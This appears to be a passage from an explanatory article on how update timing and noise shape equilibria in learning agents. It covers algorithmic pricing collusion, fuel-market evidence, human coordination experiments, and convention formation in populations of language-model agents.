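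These conditions are demanding because the firms need to know how demand works, begin and end their learning phases together, and repeatedly restart the game to collect data on its first few rounds. All firms must keep their strategies fixed during the same period, but each then decides at random whether to test its belief, so any firm may update alone. Sellers that replace their software whenever they like would not meet this condition. The long-run outcome may also take too long to arrive.

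### Is learning too slow, or exploration too low?

Slow learning is a serious weakness of the Q-learning results. With typical settings, the algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change every hour. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, similarly finds that Q-learning algorithms learn collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm.

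Frick reduced the learning time to 50,000 periods, or a little under six years if prices change hourly, but collusion became less reliable. Firms could also train their algorithms in a simulated market first. However, a literature review by Conjeaud and colleagues reports that Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that Q-learning algorithms trained outside the market they operate in do not price collusively once they enter it. For now, slow learning is a good reason not to expect basic Q-learning algorithms to collude from scratch in a real market, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that newer algorithms could.

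Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin raised a different objection, that seemingly collusive prices result from too little exploration. An algorithm that has rarely tried a lower price may underestimate how profitable it would be. This fits the memoryless algorithms well, since their high prices fade as exploration increases, but it fits the algorithms with memory less well. Calvano and colleagues found that profits tended to be highest with extensive exploration and a low learning rate, though taking either too far lowered them. In the setting they examined most closely, about half of the runs ended in an equilibrium, and the average algorithm earned only 0.2% less than it could have.

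A learned reaction can still look more deliberate than it is. Epivent and Lambin observed that Q-learning algorithms "punish" price increases as well as cuts, even when they have learned prices below the competitive level. A price war after a forced cut is therefore better evidence of collusion if the algorithm doesn't react the same way to a forced increase.

### Fuel prices in Western Australia and Germany

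Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, to help drivers compare them. Conjeaud and colleagues report that the Australian competition authority and academic economists have disagreed about its effect, but that most academic work points to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany's competition authority also collects fuel prices for drivers, through a transparency service, but stations there can change their prices whenever they like. Felix Montag, Alina Sagimuldina and Christoph Winter found that the German system made the market more competitive.

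The contrast fits the idea that simultaneous updates help sellers coordinate, but the markets also differ in other ways. A Western Australian station that sets its price too high must keep it for a whole day, while a German station can correct it within hours. Sellers in Western Australia also know when the next change will come, which makes it easier to signal a price increase and see who follows. The two markets have different sellers, and the Western Australian rule began long before stations used learning algorithms, so people may have been responsible for any coordination there.

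In Germany, too, letting firms choose their own timing didn't prevent high prices. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu identified petrol stations that probably adopted algorithmic pricing between 2016 and 2019. Margins didn't change significantly when only one of two nearby competitors adopted it. When both did, Klein reports, their margins rose by 28% on average, and the increase was gradual, as one would expect if the algorithms had to learn. German stations can see each other's current prices, and Conjeaud and colleagues found that collusion survives without synchrony under that condition.

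## Testing a prediction on a population of AI agents

The effect of timing is easier to test on AI agents than in real markets, which differ in too many other ways for researchers to isolate it. Researchers can copy a population of agents, restart it from the same point and change only the schedule of strategy updates.

### The procedure

For two agents, a test has five steps:

1. Fix the game, the learning rule and the format in which agents see each other's choices.
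2. At each ring of a clock, pick one agent to update and let the other join it with probability q. To vary the ratio of speeds, change how often each agent gets picked.
3. Give each agent the same number of updates at every q. With equal speeds, 1,000 updates each take 2,000/(1 + q) rings, which is 2,000 rings at q = 0 and 1,000 at q = 1.
4. Start from many points in each basin of attraction and near the boundary, and use the same starts and random draws for every schedule.
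5. Record the first equilibrium each run reaches. Then let the run continue and record the share of time spent in each combination of strategies.

Language models respond to the format in which they receive information. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), agents read where the others stood relative to themselves and chose to advance, stay or move back. GPT populations aligned when they read a summary but not when they read histograms. Claude populations did the reverse when the coupling between agents was stronger. A test that changed both the update schedule and the format therefore couldn't show which one caused the result.

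*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) applies the third step to population size. Its populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents trained for an average of 100,000 interactions per agent, or 500,000, 5 million and 50 million interactions in total. When agents update at different speeds, they make different numbers of updates, so an experimenter can hold only the total number of updates constant.

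The number of starts needed depends on the size of the effect. With 400 runs per schedule, a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the agents first reach A is usually detectable. Imel and Qi (2026) decided how large a difference would matter in practice before analysing their network experiment in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*. Doing so in advance makes it harder to present a tiny but statistically reliable effect as important.

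### The simulator's clock

Many simulators update all agents at once because this is the simplest code to write. They compute every agent's next strategy from the current state, then change all the strategies together. If a program instead changes each strategy as soon as the new one is computed, the agents update in a fixed rotation, in the order the program lists them. In both cases, the programmer may not have considered timing at all.

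In the textbook chapter *Robustness and fragility*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) give code for simultaneous and sequential updates and use it to reproduce Huberman and Glance's result that sequential updates end cooperation on Nowak and May's grid. They also report a 1996 finding by Mukherji and colleagues that cooperation disappears even if only about 15% of agents update out of step with the rest. Real agents are unlikely to be synchronized closely enough to prevent this.

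Other details of this model matter as much as update timing. With a payoff of 1.85 for defecting against a cooperator, cooperation under simultaneous updates falls from about 32% to about 15% if agents choose at random 4% of the time, and it can't emerge at all if agents don't also play against themselves. With a payoff of 1.3, more than half of the agents cooperated even with sequential updates, 5% random choices, no self-play and a small payoff for mutual defection. A test of whether timing matters should therefore compare update schedules at several payoffs.

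Sequential code has to recalculate the neighbours' payoffs before each comparison, or agents will respond to outdated scores. The term "sequential" is also ambiguous. In the textbook's version, every agent updates exactly once per round, in a new random order. If the program instead draws an agent at random each time, about 37% of a large population won't update in a round with as many draws as agents.

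Some simulators let the agents choose when to act next. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025), each agent reports when it will next be active, and the program adds a random perturbation to that time. This may be realistic, but agents could then update less often when they are satisfied, which would change how long the population spends in each state.

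### Estimating noise from choices

A logit agent's choices reveal its beta. If it picks the better strategy with probability p when that strategy pays D more, then

beta = ln(p / (1 − p)) / D.

Mistakes at an equilibrium can be too rare to measure. In the coordination game at beta = 4, an agent surrounded by B players picks A only once in about 3,000 choices. Showing the agent invented populations closer to the dividing line is more efficient. When half of the others play A, B's payoff is 0.5 higher, and when five sixths do, A's payoff is 0.5 higher. An agent with a beta of 4 chooses the lower payoff 12% of the time in both cases, and 1,000 choices are enough to estimate beta to within about 0.4.

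If the error rates in these two cases differ, the agent lacks the symmetry that guarantees the risk-dominant prediction. Even if they match, one should still check some choices near the equilibria, because rare mistakes there determine which equilibrium the population reaches in the long run, and a curve fitted to common mistakes may not predict them.

Language models may also prefer a label for reasons unrelated to payoffs. In *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), agents discussed mathematics problems with two possible answers. Among Llama-3.1-8B agents, the share choosing one answer position fell from 39% to 16% over the discussion, although each position was correct equally often. Swapping the names of A and B in half of the prompts separates such a preference from a response to payoffs.

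Repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in the model's sampling. Rewording it can reveal errors that repetition misses. Imel and Qi asked Qwen3-4B agents for the probability of a claim and of its opposite, with the rest of the information reversed to match. The two probabilities should have summed to 1, but their sum averaged 1.18.

### What people's choices show

*A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) examined how people deviate from best responses. *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) used the same experiments to test predictions for whole groups. In each session, 20 participants chose red or blue simultaneously for 150 rounds. Participants earned one unit for each of their four network neighbours who chose the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing an assigned colour. They saw only their neighbours' choices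 from the previous round.

Best responses made up 96% of all choices. People deviated less often when deviating lowered their payoff more, as in the logit model, and Mäs and Helbing estimated a beta of 1.5. At that value, people would deviate about 18% of the time when doing so lowers their payoff by one unit and 1% of the time when it lowers their payoff by three. Mäs and Nax found that some people deviated more than others, but that deviations showed little clustering in time or across the network.

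This small amount of noise changed the outcome. In one network with a bonus of 1, participants who always chose their best response would all have kept their assigned colours. The logit model predicted that the group would agree on one colour, and all three groups did. With a bonus of 3, both models predicted that participants would keep their assigned colours, and all three groups did.

A second network linked participants only to people with the other assigned colour. Such a network is bipartite, so simultaneous best responses can make everyone swap colours forever. With a bonus of 1, the logit model also predicted swapping for all 150 rounds, but all three groups quickly settled on one colour. Mäs and Helbing had expected this, because participants could see that their neighbours kept switching and that a best response to the last round made no sense. An AI agent that remembers several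 rounds might also break a predicted cycle, so anyone testing the theory has to treat memory as part of the learning rule.

*An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) found noise that fits the logit model less well. In each of 12 sessions, 20 students chose simultaneously between two actions for 200 rounds. Everyone played with everyone else, and the two groups of students preferred different actions. They knew both groups' payoffs, and after each round they saw how many people had chosen each action.

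More than 92% of choices were best responses, but the deviations had a pattern:

- A participant who had deviated in one round did so again in the next about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% after a best response.
- When action a was the best response for everyone, the group that preferred b deviated in 18% to 35% of choices, depending on the game, and the other group in 1% to 7%.
- Deviations became rarer over time.
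- Their frequency depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from deviating.

Some participants said afterwards that they had deviated to signal dissatisfaction. Theories that assume deviations are independent mistakes can badly underestimate the probability of several in a row. At the average deviation rate in these sessions, 7.6%, the probability of three independent deviations in a row is 0.04%. If each deviation is followed by another half the time, the probability is 1.9%.

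Differences between the two experiments might explain the disagreement. Lim and Neary point out that their payoffs took many more values, which makes it easier to test how deviations depend on payoffs. Their participants also knew what others wanted, so signalling made more sense. In one of Lim and Neary's games, equally likely mistakes and logit responses select different equilibria.

Their regression is a useful template for testing AI agents. It uses the agent's previous deviation, the payoffs from the best response and the alternative, the round, and the agent's group to predict each deviation. For logit agents, only the two payoffs should matter.

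People don't always move towards the risk-dominant equilibrium either. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* (Frey, Corten and Buskens, 2012), experienced participants coordinated on the payoff-dominant one. But these experiments don't show whether the noise in people's choices depends on timing. In the two experiments with 20 participants per session, everyone always chose simultaneously.

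### Populations of language-model agents

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models form conventions. At each step, two randomly chosen agents from a population of 24 each picked one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and didn't know that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models, the whole population shared a name by round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer.

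The names were equally good, but populations reached some of them more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at first. This bias came from how agents responded to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed first with the name M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had failed first with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time.

These preferences also affected how long conventions lasted. The committed group needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the convention. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker convention even without committed agents. Since both conventions had the same payoff, the agents' own deviations determined which one prevailed.

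Ashery and colleagues had only one random pair of agents interact at a time and did not vary this schedule. They note that some agents have had more interactions than their partners, and that experienced agents favour the stronger convention. If every agent instead met one partner per round, all agents would have equal experience, so this source of bias should disappear. Running both schedules would test this prediction.

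Simulation can reduce the number of model calls such a test needs. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces live models with choice rules extracted from four of them and runs populations for up to 100,000 rounds. With two names and a memory of five interactions, an agent has only 1,365 possible memories, including those with fewer than five interactions. One could measure a model's choice probabilities once for each memory and then simulate any update schedule.

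Other 2026 experiments use different schedules, which makes their results hard to compare:

- *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) pairs a speaker with a listener, and only the listener updates. In its mathematical model, the learning rate determines how far the listener moves towards the speaker's choice.
- *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) has agents play a prisoner's dilemma on a network. Every agent chooses in every round after reading what its neighbours did in the last one.
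- *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) counts time in interactions. In one illustrative run, six committed agents out of 24 overturned a convention in 162 interactions, or between 13 and 14 per agent if each involved two agents.

Two studies varied the schedule, but their agents exchanged opinions and had no payoffs. El and colleagues simulated 9,600 groups of 32 agents that updated simultaneously for eight rounds, and modelled the agents with a noisy response much like the logit rule. They warn that simultaneous updates can create oscillations, but report similar results from a smaller experiment with asynchronous updates.

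Imel and Qi compared simultaneous updates, a fixed rotation and a random order, with 12 agents and six rounds in every run. Across 124,416 updates, the schedule had little effect on whether giving evidence to the best-connected agents worked better than giving it to random ones. They matched the random draws and the number of updates, so the comparison is a good template for a test with payoffs. But it covers only one small model and one question, and doesn't show that timing is unimportant elsewhere.

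No published experiment seems to have varied the update schedule of language-model agents that keep learning in a game with payoffs. The dining-philosophers experiments varied the order of moves, but their agents forgot everything between episodes. We therefore can't assume that a convention that forms when pairs meet one at a time would also form, or survive, if a vendor replaced the model behind a third of the agents overnight. If the new agents all insisted on another convention, they would be a committed minority large enough to overturn some of the conventions that Ashery and colleagues studied, but not others.

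### Two vendors on one platform

Suppose a platform hosts agents from two vendors, and each agent deals only with the other vendor's agents. Each vendor runs one strategy on all its agents. One vendor updates its strategy every midnight, and the other does so at midnight on the first of each month. Each new strategy is a best response to the one the other vendor was running just before the update.

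The daily vendor often updates alone and the monthly vendor never does, so the process is separable but not regular. Best-response play therefore settles in both the coordination game and hawk-dove. The launch date decides where:

| Starting strategies | Launch on an ordinary day | Launch on the last day of the month |
|---|---|---|
| Daily vendor plays A, monthly plays B | Both play B | Both play A |
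| Daily vendor plays B, monthly plays A | Both play A | Both play B |
| Both yield | Daily vendor gets the prize | Monthly vendor gets the prize |
| Both claim | Monthly vendor gets the prize | Daily vendor gets the prize |

After an ordinary launch, the daily vendor updates first and adapts to the monthly one. After a launch on the last day of the month, both switch at midnight, and the daily vendor adapts to the monthly vendor's new strategy a day later, which reverses the outcome.

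If the vendors instead update at independent random times, with the same average frequencies, the daily vendor goes first in 30 of 31 starts, so the outcomes for an ordinary launch should occur 97% of the time. If the model is right, five or more exceptions in 40 test starts would occur only about 1% of the time, so seeing that many would be strong evidence against it.

The long-run prediction needs a separate test. If both vendors are logit agents with a beta of 2 and update at random times, they should both play B 85.3% of the time in the coordination game and hold the prize equally often in hawk-dove. Neither result should change with the ratio of their update speeds. If either does, the vendors' update rates may depend on how well they are doing, or the vendors may not follow the same logit rule.

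Collecting this evidence on a real platform would take years, because under the calendar schedule the monthly vendor plays A for about four and a half months at a time on average, and B for about 30 months. Simulated copies of the agents can quickly go through hundreds of these switches.

A hawk-dove game can also show whether the vendors plan ahead. Suppose they update at random times, both start by yielding, and their contracts end on a known date many months away. If they are myopic, the vendor that updates about once a day should get the prize first. If they plan ahead, the vendor that updates about once a month should have it at the end, because that vendor is less able to back down.

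The platform could change some of these outcomes just by changing the update schedule. If it moved the monthly update from midnight to noon, the daily vendor would always go first and the launch date would no longer matter. If it allowed both vendors to update only on the first of the month, play might never settle. The vendors could swap strategies every month in the coordination game, or fight one month and yield the next in hawk-dove.

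Changing who meets whom could remove the effect of timing in the coordination game. If the vendors had the same number of agents and every agent played with all the others, half the population would play A in either mixed start. This is below the two thirds needed to make A worthwhile, so both vendors would end up at B no matter which updated first.
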